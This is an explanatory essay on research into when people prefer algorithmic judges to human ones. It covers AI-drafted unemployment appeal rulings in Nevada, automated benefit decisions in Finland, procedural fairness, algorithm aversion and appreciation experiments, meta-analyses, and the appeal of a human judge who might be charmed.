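# When people prefer algorithmic judges to human ones, and what that implies for deference to AI

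## Algorithmic judges, and what it means to prefer or defer to one

An algorithmic judge is a computer system that decides a person's case or recommends a decision. It may be a simple statistical formula that combines a few facts about the person into a score, or a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that reads the whole file and drafts a ruling. Courts, benefit agencies and employers use such systems, and researchers in psychology, law and economics have studied whether people accept them. People want the machine in some studies and refuse it in others, partly because researchers have asked different questions of people in different positions.

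When Nevada refuses a claim for unemployment benefit and the worker appeals, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment agency was about to have a Google language model read everything from the hearing, check the relevant Nevada law and draft a ruling, which would need the referee's signature. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that hearings take place on Zoom and that the system receives a transcript, compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and passes a recommended decision to the referee for checking. Officials expected the model to take five minutes per ruling and the referee's review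 to add 10 to 30 minutes.

Kela, Finland's benefits agency, decides some routine matters without an official. Its software makes rate adjustments that the law prescribes and cancels certain benefits when a claimant does not answer a request for information. Each decision includes a notice that it was automated and instructions for appealing. So a claim may go to an official, to a program, or, in a hybrid procedure, to an official who reads the program's recommendation and makes the final decision.

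Three groups have a view on which of these is best. The claimant is the decision subject, the person whose case is being decided. The referee is the official who uses the system. The third group is observers, who include taxpayers and voters. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, Langer and Landers (2021) distinguish the same groups in the workplace and observe that research studied decision-makers first and only later turned to decision subjects and observers.

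Welfare claimants prefer human decision-makers slightly more than other people do. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked Americans who should handle welfare claims, on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). Claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points closer to the human end than other people's, and a similar gap appeared in Britain. Claimants made up only a fifth of the representative American sample, so an average over such a sample mostly reflects the views of non-claimants.

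### Four measures of preference

Dong and colleagues measured stated preference, an answer to a hypothetical question. Bambauer and Risch did too, in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, but their survey was closer to a choice. About 4,000 people each imagined one of four decisions: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described the cost, speed, accuracy and data use of both, and let them switch. Overall, 52.2% ended up with the algorithm. The share was 61% when the algorithm was cheaper or paid more and 43% when the terms were equal, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of offers in the survey.

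An actual choice of judge has consequences for the chooser, but it is harder to observe because institutions seldom offer one. Nevada, for example, does not ask claimants to consent to the AI procedure or let them pick a judge.

In other experiments, participants rate a decision already made instead of choosing between judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had Americans read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a sentencing, with either a human or an AI judge, and rate how fair the proceeding was. The human–AI fairness gap is the amount by which the AI version scores lower. A person can rate an AI's decision as perfectly fair and still ask for a human if given the option.

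The fourth measure is weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a referee thinks a worker is due 10 weeks of benefit, the program's figure is 20, and the referee settles on 14. The referee has moved 4 weeks across a 10-week gap, so the weight given to the program's advice is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives 1. The measure suits officials much better than claimants, who have no estimate to revise and only receive the result.

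Which adviser people prefer and how far they defer to it can differ even within one experiment. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants forecasting geopolitical events had to pick an adviser before they could revise their forecasts. They tended to pick a combination of human and algorithm when one was offered, but their choice made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, had also found that a stated preference for one kind of adviser did not predict how people used the advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, attribute a conflict in the forecasting literature to this difference in measures, since one line of experiments asked people which forecast they preferred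 and the other measured how far they followed it. All three works concern forecasts rather than verdicts on people, so the size of the mismatch may differ in a courtroom, but they are reason enough not to infer from a poll how officials will respond to an algorithm's recommendation.

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's and, in the strict sense, doing so while knowing that the algorithm performs better. Someone who picks the human because she believes humans make fewer mistakes may be misinformed, but she is not averse in that sense. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, people's choices depended heavily on what they knew about accuracy. 65% chose the human when they had no information about accuracy, but people split about evenly when the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Of those assigned an error-prone human and offered an accurate algorithm,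 72% switched. The 28% who stayed come closest to strict aversion, though some may just have kept what they were given, as people did throughout the survey.

Algorithm appreciation, a term from *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), means giving more weight to a judgement when it is said to come from an algorithm than when the same judgement is said to come from a person. Researchers usually measure it by weight of advice, which is how far people move their own estimates towards the advice they receive. Aversion is usually measured differently, so one person can show both. For example, a referee might say she would rather consult a colleague, but then move her estimate further towards a program's figure than she would have towards the colleague's. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both attitudes as dependent on context, not as fixed traits.

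### What makes a procedure fair

Much of the argument over algorithmic judges concerns procedural fairness, or how fairly a decision is reached, whether or not the outcome is welcome. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for it in 1980, and *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) defines each one. The criteria fit the Nevada case well.

- Consistency is similar treatment across people and over time. Two workers who lost their jobs for the same reason should get the same answer, whichever referee hears them.
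- Freedom from bias is the ability of the procedure to keep out favouritism and other external influences.
- Accuracy is the objective quality of the decisions. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge the model's decision correct nine times out of ten.
- Correctability is the opportunity to put a wrong decision right. Here the Nevada procedure has a weak point. A lawyer quoted in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explained that a district court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so a fact that the model invented and the referee signed could survive an appeal.
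- Representation is the involvement of the people whom the decision affects. The hearing provides it, provided that what the claimant said there reaches whoever decides.
- Ethicality is agreement with general standards of fairness and morality. The state senator Dina Neal raised an objection of this kind when she complained that Nevada was contracting away citizens' rights without their consent or knowledge.

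No procedure can maximise all six criteria. Tyler gives the example of a magistrate who fits each punishment to the individual offender, which improves the quality of the decisions but makes them less consistent, because people receive different sentences for the same crime. The same conflict remains with an algorithmic judge, and a program that applies one rule to everybody favours consistency over quality.

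Tyler interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that seven criteria contributed independently to their sense of having been treated fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the opportunity to be represented, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency, the most obvious strength of a machine, is missing from the list, although four earlier studies had found it to be the most important criterion. How much each criterion mattered also depended on the kind of encounter. Only 23% of these people had been to court, and none had appealed to a benefits office, so the list is only a guide to what may matter in such an appeal. Tyler's later *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* groups the criteria under two headings, fair decision-making (voice and neutrality)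 and fair treatment by the people in charge (trust and respect). It is easier to imagine a program succeeding at the first.

Tyler's larger claim is that people accept decisions and obey the law partly because they see the process as fair. MacCoun (2005), reviewing three decades of research, reports that citizens care deeply about process even when the outcome goes against them or the process is slow and costly. The bibliography *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) includes a meta-analysis of 64 studies, which found significant correlations among procedural justice, the legitimacy of authorities and compliance with the law. The results varied widely across studies, and the correlations don't show what causes what, since people who are inclined to comply may also think better of the authorities. If the claim holds even in part, a benefits agency has a practical reason to care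 whether claimants see its algorithm as fair. The agency may also be tempted to make the algorithm look fair without making it fair, because the claim concerns perceived fairness.

### From advice to binding decisions

Programs can have a smaller or larger share in a decision. At the lowest level, a program gives advice. Chen and colleagues note that in some American states, an algorithm's recommendation informs a criminal sentence that a judge still determines. At the next level, as in Nevada, the program recommends a specific decision and a human signs it. The official then checks a proposed answer for faults instead of working one out.

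At the next step up, the program's decision binds unless the person it concerns appeals. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows automated decision-making only where a legal remedy is available, and it requires the authority to inform the person concerned, according to Työmarkkinatori, the state's employment portal. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's legal register centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), describes how the centre refers a matter to a human when the conditions for automation are not met and lets people seek review of a negative decision. At the highest step, the program's decision binds and cannot be appealed.

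Under the British *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an algorithm's recommendation might still count as an automated decision even if a person signs it. The distinction matters less than it did, though. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the rules in force since February 2026 as a move from banning solely automated decisions with exceptions to allowing them with safeguards.

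Moving up these steps means delegating, or giving an AI system the power to decide, whether formally by rule or in practice by habit. Deference happens in a person's reasoning, when she treats the AI's judgement as settling a question instead of weighing it with her other reasons. A worker who asks a chatbot whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and drops the matter because of its answer, has deferred even though nobody delegated anything. Kela has delegated rate adjustments to software without anyone needing to think the software wise. In a hybrid procedure, deference can become delegation, because a referee who always defers has in practice handed over the decision, even though the rules still give it to her. The Nevada senator Skip Daly worried about this: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

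Deference can be rational when a system has a better track record than its user, as Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Suppose the program decides 90 appeals in 100 correctly and the referee 80. If she overrules the program whenever she disagrees, she will still get only 80 right. Overruling helps only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. Lange thinks people sometimes can, and he argues that the output should count as one strong reason among the user's own rather than replace them. He thinks the user should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when she has a reason the system plausibly did not consider. For example, a referee may have seen a witness hesitate on camera, which the transcript does not record.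 Such reasons are hard to act on because, Lange warns, users may assume a successful system has already considered them, and such systems show none of the hesitation that reveals a human expert's uncertainty.

Delegation can also be sound, but it can be premature or excessive. It is premature when there is not yet evidence that the system does at least as well as the process it replaces. Nevada's 90% requirement is a real test, but it does not supply that evidence by itself, because the figure can't be compared with the referees' record unless someone grades their decisions the same way. Delegation is excessive when it is wider in scope, or harder to reverse, than the evidence supports. Examples would be testing a model on unemployment appeals and then using it for disability claims, or dismissing the referees who could take the work back.

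### Risk scores and language models

The evidence also depends on the kind of machine. A risk score takes a few recorded facts, such as age and earlier convictions, multiplies them by weights that its developers fitted to past cases, and produces a number, such as the estimated chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The same facts always give the same number, researchers can check the numbers against what later happened, and someone still has to decide what to do about a high score. A language model that decides a case takes in testimony and letters and produces a ruling with reasons. It can respond to circumstances that standard forms don't record, but it can also go wrong in ways that a score cannot. In testing, Nevada's tool at times cited the wrong state law and missed some of the appeal documents, faults that the agency says it has fixed. Lange cites evidence that language models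 change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) ties legitimate authority to a sufficient understanding of what a technology does, which most people have of a calculator and few have of a chatbot. Kela's software is a third kind of machine, which applies fixed legal rules and uses no machine learning.

Findings about one kind of algorithmic judge may not apply to another. The complaint that an algorithm reduces a person to numbers fits a risk score better than a language model that has read her letter, and tests of the score's accuracy are no evidence of the model's. Yet researchers often use one word for all of these judges. Chen and colleagues treat "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "machine" and "robot" as interchangeable. Logg, Minson and Moore published their experiments more than three years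 before ChatGPT was released, so the participants who took an algorithm's advice were very unlikely to be thinking of a chatbot.

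## When people follow an algorithm's advice over a person's

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with those of statistical formulas, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. Many experts refused to believe Meehl, and for decades the evidence that people distrust algorithms was mostly stories about such experts. When psychologists ran experiments, the results conflicted. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people abandoned a formula that forecast better than they did. Logg and colleagues found that people moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

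### Losing confidence in a formula that makes mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive a human for mistakes they would not forgive in a machine. A driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably forgive herself, but if her satnav had suggested the detour, she might stop using it.

To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, each participant played a business school admissions officer and forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each student had done. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the real results, a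 third saw the model's forecasts beside their own, and a fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to make the same choice for all ten students.

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | The model's rival |
|---|---|---|---|
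| 1 | 361 | Success of business students | Own forecasts |
| 2 | 206 | Success of business students | Own forecasts (everyone saw both perform) |
| 3a | 410 | Rank of US states by airline passengers | Own forecasts |
| 3b | 1,036 | Rank of US states by airline passengers | Own forecasts |
| 4 | 354 | Success of business students | Another participant's forecasts |

In every study, people made larger errors than the model, by 15–29% when they forecast students' success and by 90–97% when they ranked states. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data from Study 3b, gives the number in each group who chose the model.

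| What participants saw first | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference to people's choices. In Studies 1, 3a and 4, people who had seen the model perform were also less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had just seen the model beat the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only these people, the drop remained in three of the four studies that varied what people saw. In the other, Study 3a, it was small enough to be due to chance.

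Participants in Study 3b who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average and that they themselves were off by 8.3. The actual errors were 4.4 and 8.3, so they underrated the model but correctly judged it more accurate. Yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Some may have believed that they could beat the model, but the group as a whole showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because it turned down a forecaster that it rated as more accurate.

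Disappointment with the model could explain part of this. Participants who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15. But people's own forecasts were just as disappointing. After practice, the number of states they expected to get exactly right themselves fell from about 17 to 8, still well above the 2 or so they got, yet they bet on themselves as often as before. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human, so the model needed a clear lead in confidence to be chosen.

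The double standard may come partly from how people think each forecaster works. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone with those beliefs may expect a human to learn from an error and a model to repeat it. The statistical model in these studies did not learn between forecasts, but the human forecasters still did not catch up with it.

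According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and the doctoral student Soaham Bharti have since explored another explanation, which is that people like the variability of human forecasts. They propose that people accept a greater chance of a very bad forecast in return for a greater chance of a very good one, especially when the outcome is uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with Study 3b, where every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. People may care more about the chance of a nearly perfect forecast than a perfect one, but the 2015 studies did not test that.

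### How a little control changes the choice

The choice in these studies was all or nothing. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people correct the model. In the first study, 288 participants forecast high-school students' scores on a standardised maths test, after learning that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% took them. The share rose to 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

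A second study, with 816 participants, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. Only 47% chose the model when they could change nothing. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, and people with that limit used only 1.3 on average. So people wanted some control over the forecast, but the amount hardly mattered within the range tested. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen describe a decision by algorithm as giving up control in exchange for the best outcome. If that is right, more people in this study were willing to make that trade when they could keep a little control.

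In a third study, 818 participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group still chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been free to adjust its forecasts in the first round were also more willing to rely on it entirely in the second (30%, against 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust them). In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues also argued that control made people more tolerant of errors, because only the group with no control became less satisfied after seeing its results. They left this argument out of the final paper because people had also seen two alternative methods before they rated their satisfaction a second time, and seeing those could have changed their ratings.

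Forecasts tended to be less accurate when people had more control over them. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model within limits were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. People picked their own method in this round, so some groups may have had more careless forecasters than others. The earlier draft also reports a study with 1,040 participants, in which some could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts about airline passengers. Of these, 77% accepted the model, compared with 47% of those who could change nothing. But the group's forecasts were no better overall, because some people made large changes and those who refused the model forecast badly.

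A further experiment with 2,014 people casts doubt on whether these effects are specific to algorithms. Some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts, and others could use another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised acceptance by similar amounts, from 46% to 69% for the algorithm and from 21% to 41% for the person. People apparently dislike binding themselves to anyone's judgement, but when they could change nothing, they were more than twice as likely to accept the algorithm's forecasts as another person's. An official who may alter a program's recommendation has the same kind of control as the participants who could adjust forecasts, though her changes may not improve the decision.

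### Giving more weight to the same advice

Logg and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the total distance. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.5. That weight is sensible when the adviser is a random stranger, because the average of two people's guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess. In earlier research, people moved only 30–35% of the way and lost accuracy as a result.

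Everyone in the experiments received the same advice, and only its label differed. If people followed it more closely when it was labeled as an algorithm's, better advice could not be the reason. Both labels were accurate, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates and averaging is a simple algorithm.

In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. People moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it was the average guess of earlier participants. Older people followed the algorithm as much as younger people did, and people more comfortable with numbers followed it somewhat more.

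Participants again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice in the next two experiments, which were closer to matters of taste, where one might expect people to trust other people. In Experiment 1B, 215 participants forecast the ranks of ten songs in the following week's pop chart. In Experiment 1C, 286 participants read a description of a single man or woman and predicted how much that person would like a potential date.

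| Experiment | Judgement | Weight when "from an algorithm" | Weight when "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A man's body weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Position of songs in the chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | A man's body weight | 0.50 | 0.35 |

These results surprised specialists. For Experiment 1D, the researchers recruited 119 academics, largely through the mailing list of an academic society that studies judgement, and offered them a chance to win $100 for accurately predicting the dating experiment's results. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it 0.11 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

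Each participant in the earlier experiments had seen only one kind of adviser, and might have reacted differently if offered a choice between the two. In Experiment 2, the researchers repeated the body-weight task with 154 people and let a third of them choose. Of these 52 people, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm's advice over another participant's.

People can appreciate an algorithm in this relative sense and still use its advice too little. In another experiment, 671 people learned exactly where the advice came from. The human advice was one person's guess, while the algorithm's combined the guesses of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single guess (a weight of about 0.5) and all the way to the combined one (a weight of 1). They gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 and the combined guess 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell much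 further short of the weight it deserved.

The human adviser in all these experiments was also an ordinary person or a group of ordinary people, never a professional. Logg and colleagues cite a study by Promberger and Baron (2006) in which people who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's. Such comparisons have their own problem, because it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves. But they are closer to the choice a claimant or defendant faces, where the alternative to the algorithm is a trained official.

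### When the rival is one's own judgement

Participants in Experiment 3 did the airline task from Dietvorst's Study 3a without seeing how well the model performed. Of those who chose between the model and another participant, 88% tied their bonus to the model, compared with 66% of those who chose between the model and themselves.

Confidence ratings suggest that appreciation of the algorithm shrank because people had more confidence in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53). Their confidence in the model was about the same whether the alternative was their own estimate (3.72) or another participant's (3.80). They had little reason to think themselves better than a stranger, since they chose before making any estimate or even seeing the facts about the state in question. Other research on advice finds the same overconfidence when no algorithm is involved.

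This matters for algorithmic judges because what people compare the algorithm with depends on their role. An official who receives a recommendation weighs it against her own opinion of the case, and algorithm appreciation was weaker in that kind of comparison. A person subject to the decision compares the algorithm with another person, so, other things being equal, we would expect her to be more open to it than the official is. But other things are seldom equal, because she bears the consequences of a mistake and may hope for a lenient human.

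Experience made people less willing to follow advice of any kind. In Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on national security, mostly as US government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice whatever its source, so they don't seem averse to algorithms in particular. The researchers cite a similar finding that experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about a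 likely verdict than law students did.

When the advice came from people, the professionals and the public forecast about equally well, but when it came from an algorithm, the public did better because they had listened to it. The evidence that taking less advice made the professionals less accurate is thin, and weaker than the evidence that they took less. It comes from three forecasts, and the advice was good for only some of them. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). The advice scored 0.08 for Tesla, 0.42 for Britain's exit and 1.55 for the cyber sanctions, which it had called 12% likely and which then happened. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that someone would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. With three different questions, the professionals might have done better by discounting the advice.

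### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

The experiments seem to conflict mostly because they differed in whose judgement competed with the algorithm's, whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and who the participants were. Experiment 3 and Study 3b are especially useful to compare because they used the same task.

| Model's rival | Had people seen the model perform? | Chose the model |
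|---|---|---|
| Another participant (Logg and colleagues) | No | 88% |
| Oneself (Logg and colleagues) | No | 66% |
| Oneself (Dietvorst and colleagues) | No | 54–60% |
| Oneself (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Yes | 42–44% |

The samples differ, so a gap of a few points between rows may mean nothing. But the results in the table, which range from strong appreciation of algorithms to mild aversion, don't contradict each other. Before seeing the algorithm err, most people in both papers preferred it, even to their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote in 2015 only that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors have cited that paper as evidence that people trust humans more than computers in general.

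The professionals in Experiment 4 also fit the pattern, because the alternative to the algorithm's advice was their own judgement, which they had more reason than most people to trust. The effect of an algorithm's mistakes is harder to generalise about. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred the advice of an "expert system" on logic problems after seeing it err. An error may therefore put people off an algorithm more in some settings than in others, and it matters whether they believe a human would have avoided it.

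The participants in the 2015 studies saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, but people rarely get such feedback on algorithms in public use. A court that detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have returned for trial, and a claimant sees only the decision in her own case. Most people would form a view of an algorithmic judge before they had any record to go by, as in Logg's experiments, and might then revise it sharply when a newspaper reported a blunder. The 2015 studies suggest that a report of the same mistake by human officials would harm their reputation less.

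### What the pooled studies say

Together, the two papers cover a handful of tasks, mostly forecasts with a right answer. Researchers have done meta-analyses of many studies to find out whether the same pattern holds elsewhere.

Zehnle and colleagues (2025) pooled 440 results and found an average Cohen's d of −0.21, which means that people preferred humans to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. For example, if people rated human decision-makers 4.5 on average on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, they would rate AI about 4.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time. Researchers can detect a gap this small in a large sample,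 but a casual observer would not notice it.

The size of the preference also varied a lot between studies. Zehnle and colleagues found that it depended on the context, the date of the study and the method used. The average partly reflects which studies researchers happened to run, so a court or an agency could not use −0.21 to predict how its own public would react.

To explain the variation, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies, including Dietvorst's and Logg's, with more than 80,000 participants in total. They proposed that people's preference depends on whether they think AI is more capable than humans at the task, and whether they think the task calls for personalisation, meaning that the decision-maker must treat each case as unique. On this account, people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable and that personalisation is unnecessary,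 and otherwise they prefer the human.

The results fit the prediction. The table gives two versions of the analysis, one without eight extreme results and one without the studies that scored below the median for quality.

| Is AI seen as more capable? | Does the task seem to need personalisation? | d without extreme results | d in the better studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.39 |
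| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.67 |

In the second row, people thought that AI was more capable but still preferred a human, because they wanted someone to consider their case individually. This is more informative than the unsurprising result that people avoid an AI they consider less capable. A worker appealing against a refusal of unemployment benefit may accept that a program applies the rules more accurately than a referee, but still want the referee because she believes her circumstances are unusual. If so, proof of the program's accuracy will not persuade her, but evidence that it takes account of unusual circumstances might. Such evidence is more plausible for a language model that reads her letter than for a score with eight inputs.

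Because the studies were not designed to test this theory, the tasks in the four groups may differ in other ways that matter. To check some alternatives, Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate 93 kinds of decision for how much logical reasoning and emotion each involved, then used these ratings in place of one or both beliefs. None of the combinations predicted when people would appreciate AI, which makes the theory more credible.

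The theory still predicts individual studies poorly. In the one favourable group, where people see AI as more capable and the task as impersonal, the researchers calculated that a new study's result would have an 80% chance of falling between −0.14 and 0.67. Some of those studies will therefore find a preference for humans. Logg's dating experiment found the opposite exception. Few judgements seem more personal than whether one stranger will be attracted to another, but people gave the algorithm's advice more weight. Perhaps this was because the participants were making a forecast about somebody else, and they would have felt differently about an algorithm that chose their own partner. A theory of algorithmic judges has to take that difference seriously, because the people being judged are always subject to the decision themselves.

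Information can also change which kind of judge people prefer. *In Praise of Computation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm, and that information about the two shifted the balance. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, people's choices likewise followed what they knew about accuracy. A preference that changes so easily looks more like a guess about which judge is better than a deep attitude towards machines. But Qin's results suggest that facts about accuracy may have little effect on people who mainly want individual attention.

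### Whether the findings carry over to language models

These preferences depend on when they were measured, and the evidence is old compared with the technology. The newest articles in Qin's collection are from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few if any of the participants had used a chatbot like it. Their beliefs about capability and personalisation concerned robots, recommendation systems and statistical models. A person who now talks to a language model every day may think it is more capable than those systems and better at dealing with an individual case. If Qin and colleagues are right about the two beliefs, both changes should make people more willing to accept an AI decision. But experience also exposes users to the models' mistakes, and in the 2015 studies, seeing an algorithm make mistakes drove people away.

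*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) had language models, rather than people, rate their trust in a human and in an algorithm on a range of tasks. Every model rated the human higher. The average gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B, and it was wider among smaller models (21 points) than among larger ones (16). Rewording the question changed the size of the gap but did not remove it.

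The models in those comparisons date from 2024 and are several generations old. They were also trained on human writing, so their ratings may only repeat what people tend to write about algorithms, and people's stated preferences poorly predict how they use advice. The ratings therefore cannot replace an experiment with human participants. They would matter more directly if a model that drafts rulings had to weigh a caseworker's assessment against a risk score. If the model gave the caseworker's assessment more weight by default, it could introduce algorithm aversion into a decision that no human had made.

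## Perceived impartiality and the wish for a favourable judge

A worker who wants a referee to hear her appeal may want individual attention, but she may also hope that the referee will like her. If so, the promise that a program treats everyone alike will not attract her. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, studied how perceived impartiality, the belief that a judge applies the same standard to everyone, affects whether people choose a human or an AI.

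In their first study, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would use personal judgement to decide whether to hire them. At the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI), and their average rating was 4.18. Yet 76.7% chose to have the human decide.

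Participants also used a slider to rate which procedure would give them a better chance of getting the job, and the average answer was 2.68 points towards the human. Their written reasons fit this pattern. One person who preferred the human wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." Of those who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because they thought it less biased.

An applicant may expect better odds from a human because she hopes to charm the manager into favouring her, or because she thinks a manager is better at recognising a good candidate. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, the overall preference for humans came mostly from people who believed that humans perform better in the real world. The first study cannot distinguish between the applicant's two possible reasons.

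### When people know which way the human leans

The second study made the human's bias explicit. Its 369 participants considered four decisions: hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. In the admissions case, they could choose between an officer who favoured good students from certain demographic groups and a program that would pick the best students regardless of nationality, gender, age or social class, with no human input. Roughly a third of the participants were told that they had the characteristics the officer favoured, a third that they lacked them, and a third that they could not know.

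Among people who knew the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human over the AI, compared with 19% of those who knew the human was biased against them. When people knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

These figures show how people choose between a biased human and an impartial program, but not whether they would believe a real program to be impartial, because the description guaranteed that the program was. The question also encouraged people to think about winning, by asking which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job, the loan or the place, or to keep their current job.

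A simple model shows what someone who cared only about winning would do. Suppose a fair algorithm gives her a chance *p* of success. A biased human gives her *p + b* if the bias is in her favour, which has probability *q*, and *p − b* if it is against her. Her overall chance with the human is then:

q(p + b) + (1 − q)(p − b) = p + b(2q − 1)

If *p* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.7, her chance of a favourable ruling is 0.58 with the human judge and 0.5 with the algorithm. She should therefore choose the human, even though she knows the human is biased and the bias may hurt her. The size of the bias affects how much she gains or loses, but her choice depends only on whether *q* is above one half. The same arithmetic applies if *b* stands for sympathy or charm instead of prejudice.

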